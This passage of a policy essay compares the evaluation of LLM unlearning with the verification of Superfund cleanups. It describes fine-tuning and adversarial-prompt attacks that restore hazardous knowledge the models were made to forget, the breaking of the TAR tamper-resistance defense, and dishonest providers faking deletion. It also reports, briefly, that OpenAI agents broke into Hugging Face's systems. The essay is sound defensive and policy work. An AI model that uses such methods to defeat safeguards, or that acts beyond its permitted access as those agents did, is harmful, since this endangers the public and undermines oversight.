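A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not restore V even though V was still there. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used for skills such as writing code. This is a serious gap in testing for weapons knowledge, where a regulator may worry more about a model's ability to diagnose a failed experiment than about any single fact.

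### How a test can supply the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests add information to the model they test. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions about other invented people rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of these people to recover, so it must have picked up regularities in the questions. For instance, a name may suggest a birthplace, or correct options may tend to be worded differently from wrong ones.

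This finding is a problem for any test that assumes its facts are independent, including Deeb and Roger's. Their 31.2 percent result shows that the birthdays were close to independent. They report no such check for the other three sets, and it would be difficult because it needs a capable model that wasn't trained on text about twentieth-century history, which is hard to find.

Prompts can carry information too. One automated attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that restores a model's answers when placed before each question. On an RMU model, it raised the WMDP biology score to nearly 55 percent. The attacked model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the string can hold

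100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers as

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string therefore had more than enough capacity to encode all the answers that it seemed to recover. A model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, and by a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough to raise that score to 55 percent.

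The string has room for the answers but may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Any other answers in the string would have to come from a model that already contained them, which is possible because the search favors strings that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the base model's.

Feng's team tried to demonstrate such a transfer. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the WMDP biology test, used that model and seven questions to find a string, and gave the string to an ordinary copy of the model. The copy's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the copy, but it may instead have helped the copy use what it already knew. Repeating the search on a model that had not memorized the test would help distinguish between the two explanations.

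Question format also mattered. On WMDP biology, the model scored 53.9 percent under the string attack when it chose a letter but only 26.3 percent when it wrote out its answer. Retraining an NPO model restored its ability to choose letters much more than its ability to rank the full text of the answers. Shone and Dunlap saw the opposite pattern in models that failed on letters but succeeded on full text, so a test that uses only letters can err in either direction.

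Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and should test the tasks people will really use the model for. In practice, evaluators would set a limit on the information an attack may add, disclose that limit, and report results for several answer formats side by side.

### Which findings survive the criticism

The findings that hold up best come from attacks that added little or no training data. Feng's team treats the recovery from five unrelated examples as evidence of weak unlearning. Five examples might teach a model a test-taking trick, such as always picking the longest answer, but that trick would score much lower than the retrained model did. Rounding a model's parameters adds no training data, so the material that reappeared afterward must already have been in the model.

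Deeb and Roger's main result also mostly holds. Better test-taking could explain a gain of a few points, as it may have for the birthdays, but probably not a return to nearly the original score.

Attacks that train on the hazardous material itself are harder to interpret. For example, the long attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* measures how much training it takes to give a model the knowledge, but doesn't show how much the model had beforehand. Recovery that appears only on multiple-choice questions is also weak evidence.

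Feng's team recommends one measure that avoids much of the problem. The adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a text y with the length of x*, the shortest prompt that makes the model produce y exactly:

ratio = |y| / |x*|

If a short prompt produces a long passage, the model must have supplied most of the passage, because the prompt is too short to contain it. A high ratio of passage length to prompt length after unlearning is therefore strong evidence that the unlearning failed. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without being able to recite any particular text about it.

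### Running the same attack on a model that never knew

The most direct remedy is the control that Chen's team used, which puts a reference model through the same attack as the unlearned model. If s_u(t) and s_ref(t) are the two scores after t steps, the quantity of interest is

excess(t) = s_u(t) − s_ref(t)

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. In their main example, they made classifiers trained on 50,000 images unlearn a set of unusual airplane pictures, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images then raised it to nearly 100 percent for many unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without the pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery came from knowledge that unlearning had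 not removed.

With typical airplane pictures, the unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike, presumably because the retrained one had learned to recognize such airplanes from other pictures. Evaluators should therefore choose test items that a reference model couldn't infer from its other training data. Siddiqui's team points out that this is harder with language models, which can infer a great deal that isn't in their training data and whose answers can depend on the wording of the question.

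In Chen's experiment, new learning could account for about 44 percent of the pruned model's rise in extraction strength after ten passes. Without the reference model as a control, an evaluator might have attributed the whole rise to surviving knowledge.

Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model only before the attack isn't enough. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The formerly bilingual model would have met the privacy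 definition of unlearning almost perfectly if judged by its outputs alone, although it had kept much of its Korean.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise recommends comparing a model's internal representations with those of a retrained model and checking whether the remaining differences are random or form a pattern. This check could complement the attack but can't replace it, because a difference in representations doesn't show how easily someone could exploit it.

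Knowledge that an attack teaches tends not to extend far beyond the material the attacker supplied. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model could answer none of 20 questions on one topic. After training on some of the forgotten facts, it gained little beyond those facts. If unlearning had only hidden the topic, the other answers should have returned too.

### Reference areas and Fort McClellan

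Soil naturally contains metals such as arsenic and lead, so even a clean site will not test at zero. For a background-based standard, crews compare the site with a reference area, which is similar land that the site has not contaminated. *Statistical Methods for Evaluating the Attainment of Cleanup Standards* (Gilbert and Simpson, 1992) is EPA's guidance on this comparison. Unlike the companion volumes on fixed limits, it presumes that the site is clean. Presuming contamination would require most measurements at the site to be below those in the reference area, and Gilbert and Simpson considered it unreasonable to make an owner clean land beyond its natural state.

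Their main tool is the Wilcoxon rank sum test. The analyst pools the measurements from both areas, ranks them from lowest to highest, and adds up the site's ranks. An unusually high total suggests contamination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference area's measurements are 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20, and the site's are 11, 14, 16, 19 and 400. The site's ranks are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which add up to 30. If the two areas were identical, the total would average 27.5, so 30 is not unusually high, even though the site's average measurement is about six times the reference area's. The total would still be 30 if the highest measurement were 21 instead of 400.

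Gilbert and Simpson knew about this weakness and recommended two further checks. The quantile test uses only the highest measurements, and the "hot measurement" comparison requires more cleanup wherever a single reading exceeds a set limit.

The rank sum test was questioned after analysts used it to distinguish contaminated soil from natural background in the Choccolocco Corridor at Fort McClellan, an Army base in Alabama. Englund (2007) investigated the test for EPA in *Performance of Statistical Tests for Site Versus Background Soil Comparisons*, using computer simulations based on the natural variability of metals in the corridor's soil. The table shows how often two tests flagged a simulated site whose average concentration was three times the background.

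| Share of site contaminated | Rank sum test, 30 samples per area | Rank sum test, 150 samples per area | t test that presumes contamination, 150 samples per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | over 95 percent | over 95 percent | over 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 76 percent | over 95 percent | over 95 percent |
| 20 percent | 30 percent | 81 percent | over 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 percent | 40 percent | over 95 percent |

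The simulations show that the rank sum test can easily miss contamination confined to a small part of a site, though they don't establish that the corridor itself was contaminated. Adding the quantile test helped, but not consistently enough for Englund to recommend the combination.

Englund preferred t tests, which compare averages, and presumed that the site exceeds the background by at least a stated amount. Because of that margin, a site no dirtier than its surroundings can pass, which answers Gilbert and Simpson's objection. Such a test wrongly flagged a clean site less than 1 percent of the time with 150 samples from each area, but about 30 percent of the time with 30 samples from each.

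A model that has lost most of its hazardous knowledge but kept one topic is like the site with 10 percent contamination. A finding of "no significant difference" from a reference model, such as a high Forget Quality score on TOFU, has the same weakness as the test at Fort McClellan. A regulator could instead presume that the unlearned model has more hazardous knowledge than the reference model by a stated margin, and require the developer to disprove this for each dangerous subject.

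The margin can't be very small. If both models score 30 percent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the 95 percent upper bound on the difference between their true scores is about 3 points, assuming independent answers.

### Why parity depends on training order

Englund adds that a real reference area always differs somewhat from what the site would have been like without contamination. Reference models have a similar problem, because training outcomes depend on the order of the data as well as its content.

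Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied what this means for "local" unlearning, which uses only the forget set to calculate its updates. Local methods, including the basic forms of gradient ascent and NPO, are efficient because they don't revisit the rest of the training data.

Their proof concerns linear models, which are much simpler than language models. Take two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, with parameters that differ by Δ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

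Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that involves the forget set. If it grew by 10 percent a step, it would be about 117 times larger after 50 steps. The models' predictions move apart too. If both models matched the same retrained model, they would have to be close to each other, so eventually at least one of them must fail to match it.

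Yu and colleagues found similar divergence in five language models with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets but varied when the copies learned to refuse unsafe requests, then had them unlearn the refusals. When they used gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 if they had come last. In the largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

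The training order also affected whether forgetting extended beyond the unlearned phrasing. Yu's team taught a smaller model two phrasings of the same unsafe answers and had it unlearn one. Only the unlearned phrasing became less likely under four of the six training orders, while both did under the other two.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, such as RMU and gradient difference, or methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training. It rules out a guarantee that a method will work on every model, but a method could still succeed on a particular one.

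Regulators can still use parity as a standard if they apply it to results. A developer shouldn't be able to rely on a method's success with other models, because the same method may work differently on a model with another training history. Regulators also don't need the full equivalence that privacy law might require, because an unlearned model can differ from the reference model in its style or its mathematics without being more dangerous. The unlearned model should only have to show no more hazardous ability than the reference model, within the margin, before and after the same attack. Where developers can afford several reference models, the spread among them would indicate how much of a difference comes from chance and training order.

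### When nobody can afford a reference model

Training a reference model for a leading commercial model would cost far more than training O'Brien's small filtered models did. Distillation would also be expensive. Lee's team came close to the resistance of a retrained model with a version of distillation that still used 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed for retraining.

Running the attack on two smaller models, one trained with the hazardous data and one without, would show how much a model learns from the attack itself. O'Brien's filtered models could serve as a shared control. But the estimate may not hold for a larger model, because larger models often learn more from the same examples.

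Evaluators can also use some of the questions as a control. Deeb and Roger's test needs no reference model if the facts are independent. To check whether retraining improved the model's test-taking, evaluators could add questions in the same style about invented facts that the model has never seen. If scores on these rise by 6 points after retraining and scores on the hazardous facts rise by 30, better test-taking probably explains about 6 of the 30. The invented questions would have to be as easy to guess as the real ones, which evaluators could check on an older model.

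Another possibility is to measure how much the model learned during the attack. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this with the training log:

EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L_test)

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples, both in bits. Suppose an attack uses 1,000 questions and the loss falls from 2 bits to 0.5. If it drops to 0.5 after the first ten questions, the total is about 15 bits. If it declines steadily over all 1,000, the total is about 750 bits. An attack that added 15 bits can't have taught the model hundreds of unrelated answers, so the model probably contained them already.

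Donoway and colleagues support the measure with theory and toy models, and show that a single example can resolve a lot of uncertainty if it reveals a general rule. A small total is therefore good evidence of recovery only when no such rule exists, as with independent facts.

Measuring a model's internals takes less work but is less dependable. Siddiqui's team found that unlearned classifiers resisted relearning better when their parameters had moved further from the original ones. But Rosati's team showed that anyone can rewrite a language model's parameters without changing its outputs, so a developer could move them far from the originals without removing any knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models whose sensitivities on hazardous text had changed more tended to recover more under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. That correlation is useful for choosing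 which models to attack first, but it is too weak to show that a particular model has lost the hazardous knowledge.

If the cause of a rise in score is still unclear after these checks, the regulator should treat it as recovered knowledge, because the developer has the burden of proof. This rule will sometimes fail a clean model. A developer who believes its model was wrongly failed can pay to train a reference model, and is better placed to do so than anyone else because it has the original training data and knows the order in which the data was used.

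## Who takes the samples and who checks them

Most evidence that unlearning worked comes from the developer, who holds the model and also has the burden of proof. Environmental cleanup has a similar weakness. The contractor hired by a contaminated site's owner often takes the samples used to decide whether its own work is finished. At the Hunters Point Naval Shipyard in San Francisco, some of the contractor's staff falsified samples.

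### Hunters Point

The Navy once used the Hunters Point shipyard to decontaminate ships from nuclear weapons tests, and the yard became a Superfund site in 1989. Under contracts from 2003 to 2014, Tetra Tech EC had to check the soil and buildings for radiation and clean up wherever it was excessive, so that the city could redevelop the land (Peoples Gazette, 2026). A high reading after cleanup meant more work before an area could pass.

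The Navy noticed anomalous soil results in 2012, and former workers began suing its contractor, Tetra Tech, the next year. The Justice Department later joined their lawsuits, which alleged that the company had misrepresented where its soil samples came from and falsified data from building surveys. Courthouse News' *US Navy contractor asks judge to approve $1.5 million settlement* reports that more than 6,000 plaintiffs also accused the company of ordering workers to destroy samples with some of the highest readings and replace them with soil from parts of the site away from the hot spots.

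In December 2017, EPA and two California agencies reviewed the soil data for Parcels B and G of the shipyard. They considered 90 percent of the survey units in Parcel B and 97 percent of those in Parcel G suspect. The Navy's own review had recommended resampling only 15 percent in Parcel B and 49 percent in Parcel G. Much of the land may have been clean, but nobody could tell from the records.

In 2018, prosecutors charged two supervisors with falsifying records, and each received eight months in prison (nuclear-news, *Widespread Fraud Lawsuit Settled for Former Hunters Point Naval Shipyard Whistleblowers*, 2026). The NRC ordered Tetra Tech to make changes because technicians had falsified soil sample records. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay $57 million for the Justice Department's claims and $40 million for Superfund costs, a total of $97 million (Maxwell, *Former Navy Contractor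 to Pay $97 Million Settlement Over Hunters Point Shipyard*, 2026). Nearly $12 million of the $57 million goes to seven former workers who reported the fraud (Mission Local, 2026).

The Navy received more than $60 million toward new tests (KQED, *Navy Gets $60 Million to Retest Parts of Hunters Point Shipyard*), but the cleanup was still unfinished in August 2026. That month a judge ruled that Tetra Tech isn't liable for the economic losses of more than 300 homeowners on the one completed residential parcel (Maxwell, *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard*, 2026). A separate lawsuit alleges that the Navy still hasn't adequately removed the radioactive waste (Khalid, *Candidates reach consensus on Hunters Point toxic cleanup*, 2026). Even honest soil sampling would not have found the roughly 200 radiological items, including uranium and thorium,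 that were discovered in a locked cabinet (reported in June by Eastman, *'Rogue Employee' Linked to Unauthorized Radiological Cache at US Navy Shipyard*, 2026).

### Which safeguards would have caught the fraud

One common safeguard is the split sample. The crew divides a soil sample in two and sends the halves to different laboratories, one of them chosen by the regulator. If the results disagree, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or cheated. Another safeguard is chain of custody, a signed record of everyone who handles a sample between the ground and the laboratory. It makes tampering harder to hide.

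A second laboratory and a chain of custody would not necessarily have exposed the fraud at Hunters Point. If a worker fills the bag with clean soil from another spot, both laboratories will correctly report that the soil is clean. The chain-of-custody form will also look perfect, because its only false entry is the location. To catch this, someone who doesn't work for the contractor has to choose the locations and watch the crew collect the soil, or go back later and take new samples.

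Going back later to measure again is called a confirmatory survey. It can be small if the fraud is widespread. If 90 percent of the records are false, rechecking two areas at random gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one with a false record. But a new measurement exposes a false record only if the soil is still contaminated. If only a tenth of the falsified areas are still contaminated, the surveyors need to check 25 areas for a 90 percent chance of finding one of those. The contractor also shouldn't pay the surveyors. The regulator can choose and pay them, then bill the site owner.

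Split samples work better for models than for soil because copies of a model are identical, while two halves of a bag of soil can differ. If two teams get different results from the same model, the difference must come from how they tested it. This happened with a method called TAR, though nobody had falsified anything.

### A defense that passed its developers' tests

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, to keep removed knowledge from returning when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. They first scrambled the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. They then trained it against simulated attackers:

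minimize over θ: λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, and E averages over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still very unsure which token comes next in hazardous text. L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ values set how much each loss counts. The team repeated this for 750 rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

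They tested the result with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. These are the results for cybersecurity, in percent:

| Model | General knowledge | WMDP score before attack | Average WMDP score after 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR | 55.8 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points, but its hazardous knowledge score was still close to chance after the attacks. In biology, that score stayed near chance under nearly every attack. Tamirisa's team reported two exceptions, both attacks that train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and expected that later work could easily fix the problem.

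### The same weights with different results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, downloaded the biology version of TAR and repeated three of the original attacks with the developers' code. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order, and they ran each attack five times.

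Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45 percent. In the repeats, the best run of every attack raised the score above 60 percent, close to the model's score before unlearning. The developers had run each attack only once, and their results fell within the range of the new ones, so they had apparently reported what they saw.

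A single run is weak evidence when an attack works only some of the time. If it succeeds in 40 percent of runs, one run will miss the problem 60 percent of the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 8 percent of the time.

Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues switched from the developers' custom training program to a widely used one, and separately adjusted how the learning rate changed during the attack. They also found that TAR probably looked strong because the first few training steps in the original attacks produced enormous updates, which seem to have broken the model before it could relearn anything. With smaller updates at the start, training went smoothly and the model recovered most of the knowledge. Training only on the retain set also brought the knowledge back, which suggests that TAR had hidden much of it.

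An earlier version of TAR failed without any fine-tuning. It scored near 25 percent on WMDP biology in the standard question format, but above 45 percent when Qi's team put the same questions into Llama 3's usual conversation format and had people or another AI model read the full replies. The newer version didn't have this fault, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

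Qi and colleagues got similar results for RepNoise, a defense meant to stop fine-tuning from making a model answer harmful questions. Repeating the developers' attacks with shuffled data sometimes made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one, and after training on 100 harmless examples, it largely went back to answering harmful questions.

They also criticized TAR's use of an average. Of the 28 attacks on the biology version, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset, and only two used the added-parameter technique that the developers knew could break it. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and two bring it to 65. The average is 27.9 percent, which looks like a success, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

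TAR also did badly in later tests. Rosati's attack broke it in about 66 steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including a version of TAR released by its developers, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack while losing at most a tenth of its score on a general test. This scale measures refusals rather than removed knowledge, so the results are weaker evidence about unlearning than Qi's experiments.

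Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas in other teams' tests the best defenses withstood several hundred. This gap can arise even when developers are honest. Tamirisa's team explains that it added some of its attacks after they had broken intermediate versions of TAR. Revising a defense until it withstands an attack is a sensible way to improve it, but its success against that attack is then only weak evidence that it would withstand others.

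### What an outside tester needs

For the same reason, testers need questions that the developer hasn't seen. A regulator could commission a private set and compare a model's score on it with its score on WMDP, which is public. If a model gets 26 percent on WMDP and 40 percent on private questions of similar difficulty, the developer has probably fitted the unlearning to the public test. The tests should run on computers that the developer can't access, because sending the questions to the developer's servers would reveal them.

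The tested model must also be the one that the developer releases. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one parameter almost certainly changes the string. A tester can publish the hash of the weights it examined, and anyone who downloads the model can check that

hash(tested weights) = hash(released weights)

A hash of the model file serves as a chain of custody and would distinguish the two versions of TAR, which behaved differently on the same questions. A matching hash identifies the file but, like the form at Hunters Point, doesn't show that the tests were any good. A compressed version of the model has a different hash and needs its own test.

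Users of a hosted model can't check a hash because they never see the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program and weights it ran. The developer wouldn't see the questions, the tester wouldn't see the weights, and users could later verify that they were talking to the audited model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of check as very close to ready for practical use, but leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

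Without such a check, a developer could return answers that didn't come from the question asked, much as someone sampling soil could fill the bag from another spot. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, where the auditor had to decide whether each reported response belonged to its input. Access to the models' internal activations mattered most, and extra queries or computing power could not fully make up for lacking it. Because the classifiers were small, the exact balance may differ for language models. Even records of a complete retraining can mislead. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can satisfy some schemes for verifying the deletion of personal data while keeping what the model learned from that data.

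Outsiders need to test tamper resistance by fine-tuning the model before release. Qi's team could check TAR because anyone could download it, but with a dangerous open-weight model, finding the problem after release would be too late. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing what their models could do once someone had removed the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims, but concentrates on models whose weights stay private.

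A law that requires an audit doesn't guarantee that auditors get useful access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They may have done excellent work within those limits, but a regulator couldn't clear an unlearned model with so little access.

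Testers need a stated attack budget. Qi's team compares this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools, and the rating does not cover an hour with better tools. A report on a model should likewise state the computing power, data, working time and types of attack allowed, as well as the number of runs. Repeating an attack is often cheap. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time takes 59 straight failures. At about $50 a run, the approximate cost of O'Brien's longest attack, that would come to roughly $3,000.

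The developer can still help. Qi's team consulted the developers of both defenses to check that it had reproduced their methods correctly, and tested the newer version of TAR at their request. But the developer should not be able to choose the attacks, stop the tests early or decide which results to publish.

### What outside checking costs

The most serious drawback is that the tests can be dangerous. A private set of truly hazardous questions, with correct answers, could help an attacker more than the model does. A successful fine-tuning test also creates a copy of the model with its dangerous knowledge restored. Each additional team that receives the questions or the weights adds another place they could be stolen from.

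Most of the testing can use a harmless subject in place of the hazardous one. The developer could apply the same unlearning method to it and let anyone attack the result, which would bring in far more testers than a regulator could hire. But a method can work well on one subject and badly on another, so a few trusted people would still have to test the real model on the hazardous subject. They could work in a secure facility and afterward delete any copies in which they had restored the hazardous knowledge.

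Qualified testers are scarce because the work requires both someone who can fine-tune a model well and someone who can tell whether its answers would help build a weapon. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in companies, who get extensive access, and a larger group of outsiders, who are more independent but get less access. A small group that relies on developers for access and future contracts may become reluctant to fail those developers' models. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers, whether or not their models pass.

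Developers also have reasonable objections to giving outsiders access, such as the need to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. In their tests for unfair treatment of different groups, additional data and computing mattered more than access to a model's internals. For some tests of a hosted model, a regulator could accept a similar trade, such as many more questions in place of internal access. But extra questions can't show whether an open-weight model resists retraining, so auditors would still have to try retraining it.

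## Reopening a decision after clearance

Even careful, independent testers sometimes clear a site that is still dangerous, because they can look only for hazards they know about, with the instruments they have. Most clearances under Superfund are therefore provisional. The government promises to take no further action against the company that did the cleanup, with some exceptions, and federal agencies differ on how broad those exceptions should be.

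### What a Superfund clearance promises

A company responsible for a polluted site usually settles with the government, agreeing in a court-approved consent decree to carry out the cleanup. In return, it can get a covenant not to sue, a promise that the government won't bring further Superfund claims over the site. Congress set the terms in 1986, and they are now in the U.S. Code's *Settlements* section. The covenant covers future liability only after EPA certifies that the cleanup is complete. Even then, EPA must normally keep the right to sue over conditions that were unknown when it certified the cleanup. It can give up that right only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the rest of the agreement provides "all reasonable assurances" that the public will be safe.

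Congress also let EPA add its own exceptions. In *Superfund Program; Covenants Not To Sue* (1987), EPA reserved the right to reopen a settlement when new information shows that the remedy doesn't protect people, even if nobody has found anything new in the ground. It did so because scientists were still unsure what hazardous substances do, how to detect them and how well remedies work. EPA's earlier policy had required an "imminent and substantial endangerment" before it could reopen a settlement. The agency dropped this test, partly because different tests for the two exceptions would have led to long disputes over which one applied.

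EPA's *Model RD/RA Consent Decree* (2024), the template for these agreements, combines the two exceptions. The government can bring a new claim if EPA learns of previously unknown conditions or information and then determines, at least partly on that basis, that the remedy is not protective. Neither new findings alone nor a reassessment of old evidence is enough.

Someone therefore has to establish what EPA knew and when. *Achieving "Some" Upfront Certainty and Resolve in Superfund Settlements* (Feltman-Frank, 2022) explains that after certification, EPA's knowledge is judged by what was in the site's decision documents and supporting records, along with anything else the company had sent EPA under the decree. This gives companies a good reason to disclose problems early, since a fact already in those records can't later count as new.

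In the examples given in EPA's 1987 guidance, a health study showing that the cleanup level was unsafe can reopen a case, but a new analysis of the same data can't. Neither can a better cleanup technology, as long as the old remedy still protects people.

Congress allowed a few clearances to be final. EPA must give up its right to reopen for material that treatment has destroyed or permanently immobilized, provided that neither the material nor any byproduct poses a significant foreseeable risk. Sealing waste in a "permanent" container doesn't qualify. EPA must also give up that right for some waste that it required the company to take away. In EPA's example, soil is contaminated 30 feet deep, but current health standards require the company to incinerate only the top five feet. The company gets a final release for the incinerated soil, while the 25 feet below stay subject to reopening.

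### The five-year review

The right to reopen a case is of little use unless someone keeps checking. For this reason, Congress required reviews at least every five years where contamination remains. EPA's *Superfund* page on the reviews quotes the requirement in full.

Under EPA's *Comprehensive Five-Year Review Guidance* (2001), reviewers ask whether the remedy is working as intended, whether the assumptions behind it are still valid, and whether anything else has come to light. The assumptions include the toxicity data and the ways people might be exposed, so a remedy can fail its review even if nothing at the site has changed.

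According to EPA's *Measuring Progress in Superfund Cleanups*, verdicts on a remedy range from "protective" to "not protective", with "protectiveness deferred" for cases where the agency lacks the information to decide. A remedy that isn't protective requires action and a timetable. After a deferral, EPA requires the missing information to be collected, usually in time for a report before the next review.

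EPA can certify that cleanup work is complete while deferring its decision on whether the remedy protects people. It did so in 2019 for General Electric's dredging of the Hudson River, which the company had polluted with industrial chemicals called PCBs. New York State sued and lost in 2021. As Feltman-Frank reports, the court held that EPA could reasonably read the law as allowing certification without a finding of protectiveness. The court also said the company was "not off the hook", and later data showing that the remedy had failed would probably satisfy the test for reopening.

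The reviews can stop once contamination is low enough for unrestricted use. This saves effort, but if scientists later find that the "unrestricted" level was too high, no scheduled review will detect the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews worked poorly in their early years. *Assessment of Failures in Long-Term Management of Contaminated Sites* (Pham, 2010), an undergraduate project covering 110 sites, cites criticism from EPA's Inspector General that reviews were late, missed problems and lacked follow-up. Pham also found that the same failures often recurred at a site, and that some recommendations had no clear connection to the problems they were supposed to solve. The work is old and modest, but we would expect repeated failures if reviewers can recommend a repair without making sure that anyone carries it out.

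### Vapor, rocket fuel and lead

Computer-chip makers in Mountain View, California, leaked the industrial solvent trichloroethylene into the ground. EPA's 1989 Record of Decision for the Middlefield-Ellis-Whisman site covered the soil and groundwater. But trichloroethylene evaporates, and the vapor can rise from shallow groundwater into buildings through cracks in the floor. In 2010, EPA amended its decision to cover indoor air, with ventilation systems among the remedies. The groundwater treatment was still running, so EPA was revising an unfinished remedy, not a final clearance. Still, more than twenty years of groundwater measurements would not have shown whether the indoor air was safe. The National Academies point out that drinking water limits, the usual goals for groundwater cleanups, don't account for exposure to vapor indoors.

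In 1994, EPA chose a plan for treating groundwater polluted with solvents around Baldwin Park, in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles. In 1997, a more sensitive laboratory method revealed perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, which had presumably been there all along at levels the older method couldn't detect. Testers also found 1,4-dioxane, a chemical used to stabilize solvents. The planned treatment would not have removed either chemical, so EPA revised the plan in 1999.

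PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, could cause the same problem on a much larger scale. By June 2020, EPA had identified 233 Superfund sites with PFAS in the groundwater, and in 2024 it designated two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under the Superfund law. Writing before the designation, Feltman-Frank thought EPA could clearly reopen a settlement if it hadn't known the chemicals were at the site. If it had known about them but hadn't yet regulated them, it would have to argue that the designation or the science behind it was new information. There was little guidance on when that argument would succeed.

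Lead turned out to be more harmful at a given level than had been thought. From 1994, EPA screened residential soil at 400 parts per million, and in January 2024 it halved the level to 200. A yard at 300 parts per million now failed the screen, though its soil hadn't changed. At the Omaha Lead site in Nebraska, EPA's 2009 decision had called for replacing yard soil above 400, so the new level cast doubt on the yards between 200 and 400 that crews had tested and left alone. A lower screening level prompts a closer look, but to reopen a settlement, EPA would still have to determine that the remedy doesn't protect the people living there.

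### The case for finality

The NRC reopens far fewer decisions. Once it has released a former nuclear site, its regulations let it require more cleanup only if new information shows both that the site did not meet the release criteria and that the remaining radioactivity could pose a significant threat to the public (eCFR). In a 1992 plan for its most troublesome sites, the NRC promised that once it had approved an owner's cleanup plan, it would not order more work because of later standards. It made exceptions for newly found contamination and for owners who had departed from the plan or given false information, but only where there was a significant threat.

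Suppose a site exposes people to 20 millirem of radiation a year, below the limit of 25, and researchers later conclude that each millirem is twice as harmful as they had thought. The site still meets the criteria under which the NRC released it, so its owner doesn't have to do anything more. Under a Superfund decree, the same discovery could reopen the case.

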